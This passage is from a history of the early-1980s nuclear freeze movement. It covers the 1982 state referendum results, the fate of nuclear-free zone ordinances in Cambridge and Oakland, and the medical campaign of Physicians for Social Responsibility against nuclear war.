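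| Place | Yes | No | Yes share | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin (September) | 641,514 | 205,018 | 76% | 24.4% |
| Massachusetts | 1,319,442 | 471,968 | 74% | 40.8% |
| District of Columbia | 79,219 | 34,366 | 70% | 23.3% |
| New Jersey | 1,255,468 | 643,780 | 66% | 34.3% |
| Oregon | 606,143 | 378,780 | 62% | 50.4% |
| Rhode Island | 161,852 | 112,011 | 59% | 37.7% |
| North Dakota | 139,089 | 98,882 | 58% | 50.3% |
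| Michigan | 1,585,809 | 1,216,172 | 57% | 42.7% |
| California | 3,795,732 | 3,439,082 | 52% | 39.6% |
| Arizona | 273,146 | 397,462 | 41% | 32.5% |

Together these come to about 9.9 million votes for the freeze and 7 million against. *The Freeze Down South* (Roach and Tullos, 1983) gives more than 11 million in favor, but that total includes 37 local referendums, of which the freeze won all but three. Roach and Tullos, like Wittner, also say the freeze won in nine of ten states, while Ranney lists wins in eight of nine. The extra state is probably Montana, where 57 percent voted against basing the MX missile in the state. Ranney listed that vote separately, but *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*, in The Christian Science Monitor, counted it with the others.

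Arizona was the only state to vote no. The Monitor interpreted this as agreement with Reagan that a freeze would lock in American inferiority. That may have been part of the reason, but Arizonans may also simply have been a conservative electorate. On the same day they rejected a deposit on bottles by two to one and voted by four to one to deny bail to accused felons who posed a danger. In California the freeze passed by only five points. Reagan had gone there in July to warn that a freeze would leave the country open to "nuclear blackmail," and Wittner describes a large effort by administration officials against the referendums.

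The places that voted were not a random sample of the country. Few southern states or cities made it easy for citizens to put a question on the ballot. In Atlanta a right-wing group blocked the vote in court, though 61 percent of people in an exit poll said they supported the freeze. Miami-Dade County did vote, and approved the freeze with 58 percent. The questions also differed. New Jersey's covered using the savings for tax cuts and human services, according to Ballotpedia's *New Jersey Public Question No. 1 (1982)*, so some people may have voted for the tax cuts.

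Even so, the freeze won majorities in industrial states, farm states and much of the West. It is less clear how strongly people felt about it. Ranney noted that it had not produced the high turnout some observers expected. Turnout on the freeze averaged 37.6 percent, against 40.2 percent for the 64 state propositions he studied. That gap means little, because the freeze average would be 41.0 percent without Wisconsin and the District of Columbia.

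Comparing questions on the same ballot is more useful, because the same people had already come to the polls. In Massachusetts 1.79 million people voted on the freeze and 1.93 million on a bottle-deposit law. In North Dakota about 238,000 voted on the freeze and 261,000 on whether to outlaw blackjack. In Oregon about 31,000 more people voted on self-service gasoline than on the freeze. The differences are small, and the order of questions on the ballot could account for some of them. But there is no sign that voters found the freeze more pressing than ordinary state business.

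A referendum also counts every yes vote equally, whether the voter spent a year collecting signatures or first read the question in the booth. Members of Congress needed to know how many people would vote against them over the issue, and they could not learn this from the returns.

### New Hampshire in 1983

In 1982 Alpert was not aware of any organized opposition in the New Hampshire towns. Some of the opposition began by accident, after McCauley showed a film about the arms race in a New London church. Several people in the audience kept telling him that the Russians always cheated and that America was behind. He told them they had a lot in common and should get together, and they founded the New Hampshire Association for Freedom through Strength, which brought in speakers and films much as the AFSC had. The Manchester Union Leader, the state's large conservative newspaper, attacked the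 freeze every day in the period before the March 1983 meetings. Opponents could then stand up at the meetings and read from it, including its charge that the KGB was behind the movement.

Alpert told the American Archive of Public Broadcasting that the freeze won only about half of its votes in New Hampshire towns that year. He blamed the opposition, and he is probably partly right. People who had heard one side in 1982 were now hearing two, and many knew little about the issue.

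But results were also closer in Vermont, where at least 17 towns and cities considered freeze questions in 1983. The Burlington Free Press reported that nine voted yes, six voted no, two reaffirmed earlier votes and one tabled the article. Some of these towns were probably considering the freeze for the first time. The places with the most willing organizers had mostly voted in 1982, so the remaining ones were likely to be harder to win, with or without an opposition. The same may have been true in New Hampshire. Support held up where local peace groups were strong. Burlington approved the freeze by 8,499 to 2,762 after a campaign that included a visit from the antinuclear speaker Helen Caldicott.

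In some places, support for the freeze was shallow enough that a rival slogan could compete with it. Voters in Sandgate, Vermont, approved the freeze in 1982. A year later they rejected a "peace through strength" resolution by just 24 to 21.

After the 1982 meetings, New Hampshire's local activists began gathering about once a month to trade leaflets and ideas. In May 1983, after the losses, they turned this loose network into a statewide organization with an elected steering committee. They began planning for the February 1984 presidential primary, when candidates would be in the state seeking votes.

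## Nuclear-free zone ordinances

Some activists wanted their towns to do more than state an opinion. A nuclear-free zone is a community whose voters or council have declared that they oppose or prohibit nuclear weapons activity there. Many of these declarations were symbolic, like the town meeting votes on the freeze. Others were ordinances, local laws that the town, city or county could enforce within its borders. An ordinance might ban weapons work, restrict the transport of nuclear materials, or stop the city from buying from weapons makers or investing in them.

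Unlike the freeze, a local ban usually didn't depend on what the Soviets did. *The Constitutionality of Oakland's Nuclear Free Zone Ordinance*, a 1990 law review note by Nevins, reports that a few communities made their zones conditional on a Soviet sister city declaring one too.

Nuclear Free America, a Baltimore clearinghouse founded in 1982, helped communities declare nuclear-free zones. At the end of 1983 it counted 31 American zones, only ten of them legally binding, according to Physics Today's *Cambridge nixes ban on nuclear-weapons activity*. *Nuclear war and the city* (2015), a history of local peace policies in four countries, gives counts of 84 in 1984, 108 in 1985 and 132 by November 1986. About half the zones were binding by 1987. The total had passed 200 when the clearinghouse closed in 1997, according to Oregon State University Libraries' *Nuclear Free America Records, 1945-2003*.

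### Laws with little to enforce

Most of the early zones had no weapons industry to restrict. Garrett Park, Maryland, put up signs in 1983 saying it was a nuclear-free zone. Takoma Park, another Washington suburb, went further. *Economic Pressures and the INF Treaty*, by the campaign group NuclearBan.US, lists it with Berkeley, California, among the first places to refuse city contracts to nuclear weapons companies and give up investments in them. Such a policy requires a list of these companies, so Nuclear Free America compiled a database of weapons contractors, which socially responsible investment firms also used.

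Larger cities could easily pass a ban that affected nobody. In November 1983 the council in Madison, Wisconsin, voted 14 to 7 to use zoning to prohibit the production of nuclear weapons and their components, which nobody in the city was making. Chicago's ordinance gave private companies two years to end their weapons work and exempted the federal government. Nevins calls the ordinance wholly symbolic because surveys of more than 300 Chicago firms with federal contracts found none doing such work.

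In Hawaii County, a nuclear-free law did apply to someone, and the county council weakened it. The county adopted the binding ordinance in 1981. In 1984 a dispute arose over a visit by the warship USS Ouellet to Hilo Harbor for a festival, and the council amended the law to exempt the American military. Supporters of the original ordinance forced a vote on restoring it in November 1986 and lost, 65 to 35 percent.

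### The Cambridge referendum of 1983

The Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, designed guidance systems for the MX missile and the submarine-launched Trident II. It employed about 1,800 people and received about $120 million a year in military contracts. Activists from Mobilization for Survival proposed an ordinance that would have made it a crime to research, develop, produce, store or transport nuclear weapons or their components in the city. The ban would have taken effect in October 1985, which would have given Draper about two years to convert to other work.

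The campaign needed 4,000 signatures to reach the ballot. Opponents on the city council tried more than once to keep the question off the ballot, and Draper's lawyers challenged the signatures before a state commission, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Jeopardizes Nuke Free Referendum*. The freeze campaign's advisory questions had seldom met such resistance.

Early that summer, pollsters working for Draper found that voters favored the ordinance two to one. The laboratory had no reason to exaggerate its opponents' support, so the lead was probably real. Draper then organized Citizens Against Research Bans, chaired by Ernest May, a Harvard historian. The group hired two public relations consultants and recruited professors from Harvard and MIT. On November 8, 1983, about 60 percent of voters rejected the ordinance.

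Money was one reason the Cambridge ban failed. Opponents raised $540,000 and supporters about $35,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Corporations Helped Halt Nuclear Free Cambridge* (1983). About 29,000 people voted, so opponents raised nearly $19 per vote cast and supporters a little over $1. Companies across the country had reasons to oppose the ban, and half of the opponents' money came from outside Massachusetts. An AT&T spokesman described his company's $5,000 gift as a business expense. Litton, a California firm that made navigation systems for cruise missiles, was worried about its business partners in Cambridge and about a city council near its own plant that was considering a similar law.

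The opponents also had an argument that worked in a university city. May said the ordinance would outlaw teaching about arms control and writing software with many uses, including helping to guide nuclear-armed aircraft, and he thought it violated the First Amendment. Richard Schreuer, an organizer for the ordinance, replied that it exempted basic research not primarily aimed at developing weapons and left people free to think and speak about them. His reply deals well with teaching but is less convincing about software, because a program that a company sells for several purposes is a product, not basic research.

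Supporters remembered advertisements showing scientists behind bars, and one supporter called them deceptive in Tishchenko's *Local Activists Go Nuclear*. The ads were certainly meant to frighten people, but the ordinance did carry criminal penalties. Gomez (1983) reported in *Draper Staff Opposes Nuclear Free Referendum* that Draper employees packed a public forum before the vote with signs such as "The Kremlin wants Draper Labs shut down."

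Only about 180 Draper employees lived in Cambridge, out of some 45,000 voters, so their votes could not have decided the result. The opponents had to persuade thousands of people with no job at stake. Many of them probably supported the freeze, since Cambridge had backed a moratorium on nuclear weapons in a non-binding referendum in 1981, a year before the state voted for the freeze. But a voter could support the freeze and still not want to prosecute local engineers.

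### Local powers and national defense

Even if the ordinance had passed, Draper could have challenged it in court. Towns act under the police power, the general authority of states to protect public health, safety, order and morals. A town uses it, for example, to keep a chemical plant away from houses. But the Constitution's Supremacy Clause puts federal law above local law, and its war powers give Congress responsibility for the armed forces and the common defense.

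Federal law overrides, or "preempts," local law in two main situations. In the first, Congress has taken over an entire subject, leaving no room for local rules. In the second, a local rule conflicts with a federal one, either because nobody can obey both or because the local rule obstructs what Congress was trying to do. Courts usually start by presuming that Congress did not intend to override traditional local powers.

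A town's stated reasons can therefore matter as much as what it bans. Only the federal government regulates the radiation safety of nuclear power. But in 1983 the Supreme Court let California refuse new nuclear plants until their waste could be adequately stored, because the state said it was concerned about the cost of having nowhere to put it. Advocates of local limits on data centers could face similar questions about their reasons.

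Judges in two state cases from 1985 disagreed widely about nuclear weapons. In New York City, a proposed charter amendment would have barred the military from using city property or money for nuclear weapons facilities. Two courts held that the amendment's only purpose was to obstruct a defense policy its supporters disliked, and that even sincere fears for local safety could not override that policy. The state's highest court then decided the case on other grounds, so this reasoning set no precedent in New York.

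The other case came from Cambridge, where a city regulation banned the testing, storage, transport and disposal of certain chemical warfare agents. Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm that had also opposed the 1983 referendum, challenged the rule and lost. Massachusetts's highest court found that the rule had only a speculative and indirect effect on national defense, since the government could test the chemicals elsewhere and nothing suggested that a densely populated city was especially suited to the work. Cambridge thus kept its ban on chemical weapons research, although its voters had rejected a ban on nuclear weapons research in the referendum. The chemical rule was narrow, and the city could defend it as a way to protect nearby residents.

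### The federal case against Oakland

In November 1988, 57 percent of voters in Oakland, California, approved Measure T, a much broader law that banned weapons work and nuclear reactors, regulated the transport of nuclear materials, and restricted the city's dealings with weapons makers. Unlike Chicago's ordinance, it also applied to the federal government. The Navy had several bases in the area, and nearby Alameda was home port to a third of its nuclear-powered surface warships.

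Most Oakland politicians had not supported the measure, but in May 1989 the city told the federal government it would try to enforce it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oakland Ban Draws Controversy*. Weapons makers complained to Washington that the law could interfere with their contracts. In September the Justice Department sued, the first federal challenge to a local nuclear-free zone.

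Judge John Vukasin ruled against Oakland in April 1990 without a trial. He left the city the right to put up its signs and to stop buying Treasury bonds in protest, as Los Angeles Times' *Oakland A-Weapons Ban ‘Invalid’* (1990) reported. In his August opinion, he called the law "so comprehensive, so complete, so all-encompassing" that it was bound to conflict with federal authority. He followed the New York courts and treated the Cambridge chemical rule as different because it was a narrow health measure, while he thought Oakland was trying to change the country's nuclear policy.

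Vukasin's reasoning is open to criticism. He accepted that the law would interfere only slightly and would not by itself seriously endanger national security, but held that it interfered "directly and substantially" because it was so broad. Nevins also objects that he cited no facts to support his finding that the law regulated nuclear safety, and did not consider whether the city had legitimate economic reasons for it. The transport rules were harder to defend, because the Department of Transportation had already found them inconsistent with federal regulations.

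The city decided not to appeal. Others tried, but Judge Schroeder of the federal appeals court noted that they had never become parties to the case. In March 1992 the court rejected their attempt on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Measure T was constitutional.

That June the city council voted 9 to 0 for a replacement. The City of Oakland's ordinance of 1992 recalls in its preamble that Oakland voters had supported a bilateral freeze ten years earlier. Its terms are much milder than those of Measure T:

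| Subject | Measure T, 1988 | Replacement, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Covered | Exempt |
| Weapons work | Banned after two years | Allowed on federal or state land, and elsewhere with a permit |
| Transport on city streets | Advance notice to residents | Designated routes, which the city asks federal agencies to use |
| City contracts | No weapons makers unless there is no reasonable alternative | Usually a 5 percent preference for other companies in sealed bidding |
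| Reactors | Banned | The city states its opposition |

The new permit rules look like ordinary land-use regulation. The city manager has to consider earthquake faults, nearby homes and access for emergency crews, and may issue a permit only if the benefits to residents clearly outweigh the risk. This gave Oakland a better legal defense than it had in 1990. But the preamble describes weapons work as an affront to public morality, which a hostile judge could have cited as evidence that the council still cared more about nuclear policy than about local safety.

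### Can a city refuse to buy from weapons makers?

A purchasing ban seems easier to defend than a ban on weapons work, because a city is spending its own money and no company has a right to its business. But Borchers and Dauer (1988), in *Taming the New Breed of Nuclear Free Zone Ordinances*, argued that purchasing bans were unenforceable too, partly because state laws often required cities to accept the lowest responsible bidder. They also thought that blacklisting weapons makers amounted to regulating weapons production, which federal atomic energy law did not allow, and that it interfered with federal control of military and foreign affairs. Vukasin struck down Oakland's contracting rules along with the rest of the ordinance.

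In 2000, the Supreme Court considered a similar policy unrelated to nuclear weapons. Massachusetts had restricted state purchases from companies that did business with Burma, whose military government was abusing human rights. State agencies generally had to choose another bidder over such a company if the other bid was no more than 10 percent higher. Congress then passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*, the justices unanimously held that the federal law preempted the state law because the state law undermined the president's flexibility and applied pressure that Congress had chosen not to apply.

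*Crosby* makes it hard for a city to defend a purchasing rule merely by arguing that it is acting as a customer. Oakland's 5 percent preference works much like the Massachusetts rule. However, the Court relied on a conflict with a particular federal statute and did not decide whether all local measures that touch on foreign policy are invalid, so anyone challenging Oakland's preference would still have to show what federal law or policy it obstructs. Gillman, Graber and Whittington (2013), introducing the case in *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council*, place nuclear-free zone declarations among the "largely symbolic" local measures on foreign policy. A declaration that only states an opinion restricts nobody, so *Crosby* gives a court little reason to strike it down.

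### Choosing between a law and an opinion

By late 1983 hundreds of city councils had endorsed the freeze, but only about ten communities had binding nuclear-free zones, partly because the zones were newer. Freeze endorsements were also advisory, so a council could pass one without facing legal objections from employers. This gave organizers who wanted a long list of supporters good reason to ask for an advisory vote.

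Unlike an advisory vote, an ordinance can give officials continuing duties. Oakland's 1992 ordinance requires the city manager to report on compliance and the council to hold a hearing every year. Companies seeking city contracts must complete a nuclear-free disclosure form, according to Oakland Wiki's *Measure T*. These duties are modest, and the city's purchases are small compared with the Pentagon's, but the duties give officials a reason to return to the subject after the campaign ends.

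The laws with the best chance of changing weapons work were also the most likely to fail. Broad bans in Cambridge and Oakland threatened important work, and voters rejected Cambridge's while a court struck down Oakland's. Cambridge's chemical rule suggests that a city could sometimes restrict weapons research by targeting a specific local danger. This would have been a poor substitute for a freeze, since the research could move to another town.

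Nevins expected the Oakland ruling to discourage other cities, partly because fighting the federal government is expensive. Still, in December 1990, 62 residents of Monson, Maine, petitioned for an ordinance banning nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, according to the Bangor Daily News article *Voters to consider nuclear restriction*. The ordinance would have applied to the Air Force by name and set fines of at least $2,500 a day. The residents also wanted the town to oppose an Air Force radio tower planned for the area. The ordinance would have had little chance against a federal lawsuit, but the petition got them a special town meeting about the tower.

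## Physicians for Social Responsibility

Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) relied on people's trust in doctors to describe what a weapon does to a human body, though doctors could not ban weapons work. PSR was an issue-based professional group, formed by members of one occupation to campaign on a single question. The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians are professional societies, which are general membership bodies for an occupation. PSR recruited doctors one at a time, and some of them then took its argument into their own societies and hospitals.

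### The 1962 papers

In March 1961 the Boston cardiologist Bernard Lown and his research fellow went to hear Philip Noel-Baker, a British winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, speak about radiation from nuclear tests. Scientists had been finding strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's teeth. Alexander (2013) recalls in *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility* that a small group began meeting in Lown's living room a few days later. They looked for medical studies of what a modern nuclear weapon would do to a city, found nothing satisfactory, and decided to write their own.

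The New England Journal of Medicine published the results on May 31, 1962. According to Miller's *Chain Reactions* (2018), the papers simplified an attack that a congressional subcommittee had thought likely. In this scenario, a 20-megaton bomb, equal to 20 million tons of TNT, would explode on the ground in Boston, and an 8-megaton bomb would hit an air base to the northwest. The larger bomb would destroy even deep blast shelters within four miles, an area that held most of Boston's medical facilities and staff. About two million people would die at once, and another million would need treatment. Lown and two colleagues, Victor Sidel and Jack Geiger, expected injured survivors to ask doctors for euthanasia on an unprecedented scale. They concluded that physicians had to explore preventing nuclear war as a new kind of preventive medicine.

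The journal's editorial board strongly opposed publishing the papers because it considered nuclear weapons a political subject. The editor, Joseph Garland, published them anyway. The authors were immediately regarded as experts, and the Defense Department asked them to help define the medical problems of an attack. PSR grew from a dozen or so Boston members to several hundred around the country.

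In the late 1960s many members turned to the Vietnam War and domestic issues, and better relations with Moscow made the threat of nuclear war seem less urgent. One doctor, Richard Feinbloom, kept PSR's nonprofit status active through these years. Helen Caldicott, an Australian pediatrician working in Boston, began reviving the group in 1978 with the help of Sidel and other former members.

### From ten doctors to thousands

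| Date | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1961–62 | About a dozen | Alexander |
| After May 1962 | Several hundred | Alexander |
| 1979 | 10 | Time |
| April 1981 | About 4,000 | Synapse |
| Early 1982 | 11,000, in 85 chapters | Time |

The 1981 figure comes from Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1981), a reprinted student newspaper article from the University of California, San Francisco. The figure of about 55,000 that circulates for the mid-1980s is the least certain. The Swarthmore College Peace Collection's guide to PSR's own papers, *Physicians for Social Responsibility Records*, lists 239 linear feet of unprocessed material but no membership totals that could confirm any of these numbers.

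By early 1982 PSR had about as many members as Massachusetts had physicians. It had a staff of 22 and an annual budget of $600,000, fifteen times what the freeze campaign had in its first year, as Kehler remembered it.

Time gave much of the credit for PSR's growth to Caldicott, who toured the country speaking. According to the abstract of *Medical profession and nuclear war*, a social history, health professionals have usually become active when government policies made nuclear war seem more likely. Caldicott's speaking and government policy probably both mattered. PSR had about 4,000 members three months after Reagan took office, so much of the early revival must have come before his officials started talking about surviving a nuclear war. It added another 7,000 in the year they talked about it most.

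### One bomb on the audience's own city

PSR's main recruiting event was a symposium on the medical effects of nuclear war. Speakers described the blast, fires and radiation that one bomb would cause in the audience's own city. They gave the numbers of dead and burned, and compared the number of injured with the doctors and hospital beds that would be left. Thomas Halsted, PSR's director, told Time that "the coffee cups stop rattling" when speakers reached the effects of the bomb.

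In February 1980, hundreds of doctors, students and activists met at Harvard for two days to consider a nuclear attack on Boston. Howard Hiatt, dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, described a 20-megaton explosion that would kill more than two million people instantly and five million or more later, according to The Harvard Crimson. That is more than the population of Massachusetts, so either Hiatt was including people in other states or the newspaper misreported him. It also quoted him as saying that there would be about 17,000 survivors in need of care for each doctor. At the end of the meeting, nine physicians urged people to send telegrams to President Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev.

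A smaller bomb makes the calculation easier to follow. American College of Physicians' *The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War*, a position paper published in 1982, uses a congressional study of a one-megaton explosion in central Detroit:

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| People killed | 250,000 |
| People injured | 500,000 |
| Hospital beds in and around Detroit before the attack | 18,000 |
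| Beds left relatively undamaged | 5,000 at most |
| Injured people for each remaining bed | 100 |
| Share of the injured who could have a bed | 1% |

Even 1 percent is optimistic, because it assumes that all 5,000 beds are empty. If patients already occupied three-quarters of them, one injured person in 400 would get a bed. The calculation also leaves out help from other cities, which would be available after a single explosion. But even if ambulances and aircraft could reach 50,000 beds elsewhere, those beds would hold only another tenth of the injured.

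A bed would also be of little use without staff and supplies. Hiatt had described a 22-year-old man with third-degree burns over 85 percent of his body. He had six operations in a specialized burn unit and received 147 units of red blood cells and 281 of plasma, but died on the thirty-third day. The College expected one explosion to cause tens of thousands of similar burns. Ten thousand such patients would need almost 1.5 million units of red cells. The Hiroshima bomb left 1,654 of the city's 1,780 nurses dead or too badly injured to work.

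In November 1983 the Massachusetts Department of Public Health also used this method. Its *A Public Health Concern* extended the 1962 estimates to 20-megaton explosions in Boston, Worcester and Springfield. The department projected about 3.3 million deaths and 2.2 million injuries, with fewer than 2,400 physicians left in the state. That is more than 900 injured people per doctor, far below the 17,000 that the Crimson attributed to Hiatt but still too many for a doctor to treat.

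The department probably overstated the loss of doctors. It seems to have counted every physician living around the three cities as dead, although it expected many of their neighbors to survive with injuries. If half of those physicians could still work, each doctor in the state would have about 325 injured people to treat. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, which made the method hard to attack.

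### Is preventing nuclear war medical work?

PSR argued that preventing nuclear war was part of doctors' job, because they could not adequately treat its victims and had a duty to prevent what they could not treat.

The claim about treatment is very strong for an attack on American cities. According to The Harvard Crimson (1981), Herbert Abrams, a Harvard radiologist, estimated that one such attack would immediately kill 86 million people, and he expected infection and communicable disease to be the worst medical problems among survivors. The claim is weaker for a war involving only a few weapons. The College called medical planning for nuclear war futile, but it wanted doctors trained to treat blast, burn and radiation injuries after accidents at nuclear plants, and the same training could save some people after a bomb. It would be more defensible to say that no amount of planning could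 make a nuclear war medically tolerable.

The duty to prevent what doctors cannot cure had many precedents in public health. Doctors had long accepted compulsory chest x-rays and the reporting of infectious diseases, as Maddocks (2014) points out, though many thought public health was dull and associated it with left-leaning colleagues. But doctors usually know how to prevent the diseases they campaign against, such as by providing clean water to prevent cholera. Americans disagreed about how to prevent nuclear war. A Pentagon spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Mark Foutch, told Synapse that the country avoided war by keeping forces strong enough to deter an attack.

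Foutch and PSR therefore agreed that the aim was to prevent war. PSR supported the freeze, but its medical argument could not show that a freeze would do this better than new missiles would. Showing that required comparing the two arsenals and judging how each government would behave, as the Catholic bishops did.

In 1961 many doctors thought their profession had no expertise in these questions and should leave them alone. PSR answered in its early statement of purpose, which Alexander reprints, that a physician is both a scientist and a clinician. As a scientist, he should study the medical effects of nuclear war and share what he learns with the public. As a clinician, he is used to making life-and-death decisions from incomplete data. The point about scientists is persuasive, because officials who plan for a nuclear war need to know how many people hospitals could treat. The point about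 clinicians is weaker, because experience with uncertain diagnoses does not help a doctor judge what Soviet leaders intend.

The historian Paula Michaels gave Miller a different answer, that counting the doctors who would survive and choosing not to count them are both political acts. Silence would have helped officials who said the country could survive, so this is a good reply to people who wanted medical journals to avoid the subject, but it doesn't give doctors any special authority on treaties.

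Synapse's report on Caldicott's talk in San Francisco in April 1981 contained two errors of the kind that opponents could use to dismiss the medical facts as well. It reported her as saying that a one-megaton bomb was equal to 20 million tons of TNT, when the correct figure is one million. It also reported her as saying that the Soviets had signed both SALT treaties and the United States had not, but American presidents had signed both. The reporter may have made the mistakes.

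Abrams later tried to address the gap in expertise. He moved to Stanford in 1985, where he taught radiology and worked with its arms control center. In the Los Angeles Times article *A Doctor Who Prescribes World Nuclear Antidotes*, he says doctors were suspicious of arms controllers, who they thought wanted to manage the stockpiles.

### The medical societies

In 1961 the American Medical Association (AMA) was busy fighting government health insurance, and organized medicine generally ignored nuclear weapons. By the spring of 1981 PSR members had approached the AMA's trustees, who planned to discuss the subject that June. In December the AMA adopted a statement promising to help educate the government and to prepare material for doctors and the public on the medical consequences of nuclear war.

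The governing board of the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, went further on April 16, 1982, declaring that prevention was "the only reasonable medical response" to nuclear weapons. It asked for more teaching on the subject, including elective courses like those already offered at four medical schools. It also urged the federal government to keep talking with other countries about mutual disarmament, but did not mention the freeze.

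The College's position paper clearly shows PSR's influence. It quotes an article by Lown, Abrams and two colleagues on why the public listens to doctors, and its reading list includes the 1962 papers and work by Caldicott and Geiger. But two of the paper's three positions are about radiation accidents. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, worried patients called their doctors, who often could not answer their questions. The College therefore had a practical reason to study radiation, and PSR's argument gave it a reason to extend that study to war.

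Both societies chose to run their own program, one of the four levels of support, and like the Catholic bishops they did not endorse the freeze campaign. Their teaching was still valuable to the campaign, because an internist who would have ignored a peace group's leaflet might read the same casualty figures in a statement from his own College.

### The Pentagon's hospital plan

A dispute over hospital beds required more of doctors than teaching did. In 1980 the Defense Department created the Civilian-Military Contingency Hospital System to care for soldiers wounded in a large war overseas. The Pentagon had about 18,000 military hospital beds in the country and wanted 50,000 more. Civilian hospitals with more than 150 beds would sign a nonbinding agreement to provide at least 50 staffed beds and take part in a yearly drill.

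The AMA and the American Hospital Association backed the plan, but it ran into trouble around San Francisco. Flower and Jacob (1982), in *Making the Unthinkable Appear Routine*, an account by two activists, describe how hospitals there refused:

- At Contra Costa County Hospital, the medical staff formally declined in September 1981. Its president wrote that joining would give "tacit approval for the planning of a nuclear war."
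- At San Francisco General, unions, Latino groups, young doctors and others held a rally of almost 100 people, and an administrator who had been about to sign backed down.
- The University of California kept its three large teaching hospitals out after public protests.
- Stanford voted not to join after its medical staff objected.

PSR joined the opposition after local unions and community groups had started it. It wrote to the chiefs of staff at eligible hospitals in the area, and 90 physicians at a Kaiser hospital in San Francisco then signed a resolution against taking part. Archbishop Quinn, who later toughened the Catholic bishops' language on first use of nuclear weapons, also urged Catholic hospitals to oppose the plan, and at least one withdrew. Private hospitals were generally more willing to sign up for the plan, sometimes without telling their employees.

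Synapse's *This Date in UCSF History* (1982) summarizes statements from both sides that the New England Journal of Medicine printed on March 25, 1982. John Beary, a Pentagon health official, said the plan was for a conventional war, but conceded that nobody could rule out the use of nuclear weapons. PSR's executive committee quoted administration advisers who expected to use battlefield nuclear weapons if the Soviets were winning. The committee also argued that the military already had access to far more beds than it admitted.

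PSR's medical argument fits this dispute poorly. The plan assumed that American hospitals would be intact and that most of the wounded would have ordinary injuries, which doctors can treat. To oppose it, PSR had to argue that preparing for such casualties would make officials more willing to start a war that might become nuclear. That is possible, but doctors have no special knowledge of how officials think.

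In *Doctors Obstructing Plans for Combat Medical Care* (1982), the Association of the United States Army accused PSR of putting politics ahead of soldiers who might die untreated. The accusation of bad faith is unfair, because PSR believed it was helping to prevent those casualties. But if a war had come anyway, the soldiers would have needed the hospital beds. Flower and Jacob complained from the left that PSR objected only to nuclear war and had nothing to say about conventional wars in places like Central America. That narrow focus probably helped PSR recruit doctors who would not have joined a general antiwar group.

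The refusals did not stop the plan. Hospitals had pledged about 19,000 beds by October 1981, and by the following March Beary reported nearly 36,000 beds at 433 hospitals, over 70 percent of his goal. The refusals mattered more as publicity. They also fall outside the four levels of support, because the hospitals withheld beds from the Pentagon without giving anything to the freeze campaign. The AMA could promise to teach the public about nuclear war while supporting the plan, so its statement was a poor guide to what it would do when the government asked doctors for help.

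### Caldicott's style

Caldicott was PSR's best recruiter, and Time called her manner "hellfire oratory." In San Francisco she told an audience of 180 that the planet was terminally ill, described people sucked out of buildings, and mourned the end of Bach and Brahms. She advised doctors to respond to a patient who asked about the Russians by saying they were worried about the patient's children. This answer was probably effective, but it avoided a fair question.

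Halsted wanted PSR to take a drier approach. He told Time that PSR had credibility as a "scientific, single-issue organization" focused on nuclear war and its medical consequences. Caldicott also opposed nuclear power and called the freeze only a first step. She had founded a separate group, the Women's Party for Survival, and hoped it would lobby Congress while PSR concentrated on education.

Both had a point. Casualty tables alone had not kept PSR going in the 1960s, and an audience that felt nothing would have had little reason to join. But the American College of Physicians could adopt a calculation about Detroit far more easily than an emotional appeal about extinction. When Caldicott gave up the presidency in 1983, PSR still had the calculation, and other professions were already forming groups on its model. PSR's membership began its long decline only later in the decade.

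### Soviet and American doctors

PSR could tell Americans about the medical effects of nuclear war, but the freeze also required Soviet agreement. Lown had been friends for some years with Evgeni Chazov, a leading Soviet cardiologist. At a 1979 meeting in Geneva, they decided to hold an international conference, according to *The Second Congress of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War*, a report in a British medical journal. The next year, they and several colleagues founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW).

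International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) held its first congress at Airlie House in Virginia in March 1981, with 73 physicians from twelve countries. Its *1981 Airlie House Congress Declaration* (1981) made PSR's argument in almost the same terms, warning that a nuclear war would destroy hospitals and kill or disable most medical workers. PSR later became IPPNW's American affiliate.

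Some medical bodies kept away. The council of Britain's Royal College of General Practitioners advised its president not to attend the second congress, held in Cambridge, England, in April 1982. The decision drew wide criticism, and the editor of the college's journal then went as an observer.

IPPNW could reach the Soviet public, which a New England town meeting could not. In June 1982 Soviet national television broadcast in full a discussion among IPPNW doctors. IPPNW's *Studies, reports, other print resources (chronological)* claims that millions of people saw it and that American networks refused to show it. The broadcast gave Soviet viewers information they might not otherwise have had. But the state controlled Soviet television, so the broadcast shows that the government found the message acceptable. Viewers also had no equivalent of Question 7 to vote on. Critics accused IPPNW of spreading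 Soviet propaganda.

IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985. By then its affiliates had about 145,000 members in forty countries, Miller reports. The prize came after the freeze resolution had failed in Congress, but it gave international recognition to an idea that the New England Journal's editorial board had once considered too political to print.

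## Lawyers, teachers, scientists and women's groups

Teachers, lawyers, engineers and scientists also campaigned against nuclear weapons. Some asked an existing professional society to pass a resolution or publish a study. Others started issue-based professional groups like PSR, whose members all agreed with the group's purpose. Activists also organized around a social identity, most often as women, and didn't need a particular job to take part.

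An existing society already had members, money and a respected name, but many of its members had joined for other reasons and could object. People who founded a new group avoided that problem but had to recruit members, raise money and earn a reputation themselves. Women's groups could recruit from half the population, though officials found it easier to dismiss their members as uninformed.

### Lawyers, designers and psychologists

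Several other professions formed antinuclear groups in the early 1980s. *Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility* (Sperry, 2018) describes how designers in New York, Chicago and San Francisco found one another and formed a national organization. Psychologists followed with their own group in 1982.

Lawyers formed at least two groups. The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy began in 1981, and its *Short History of LCNP* traces the group partly to a Princeton paper arguing that using nuclear weapons was illegal. The Lawyers Alliance for Nuclear Arms Control was active by January 1982.

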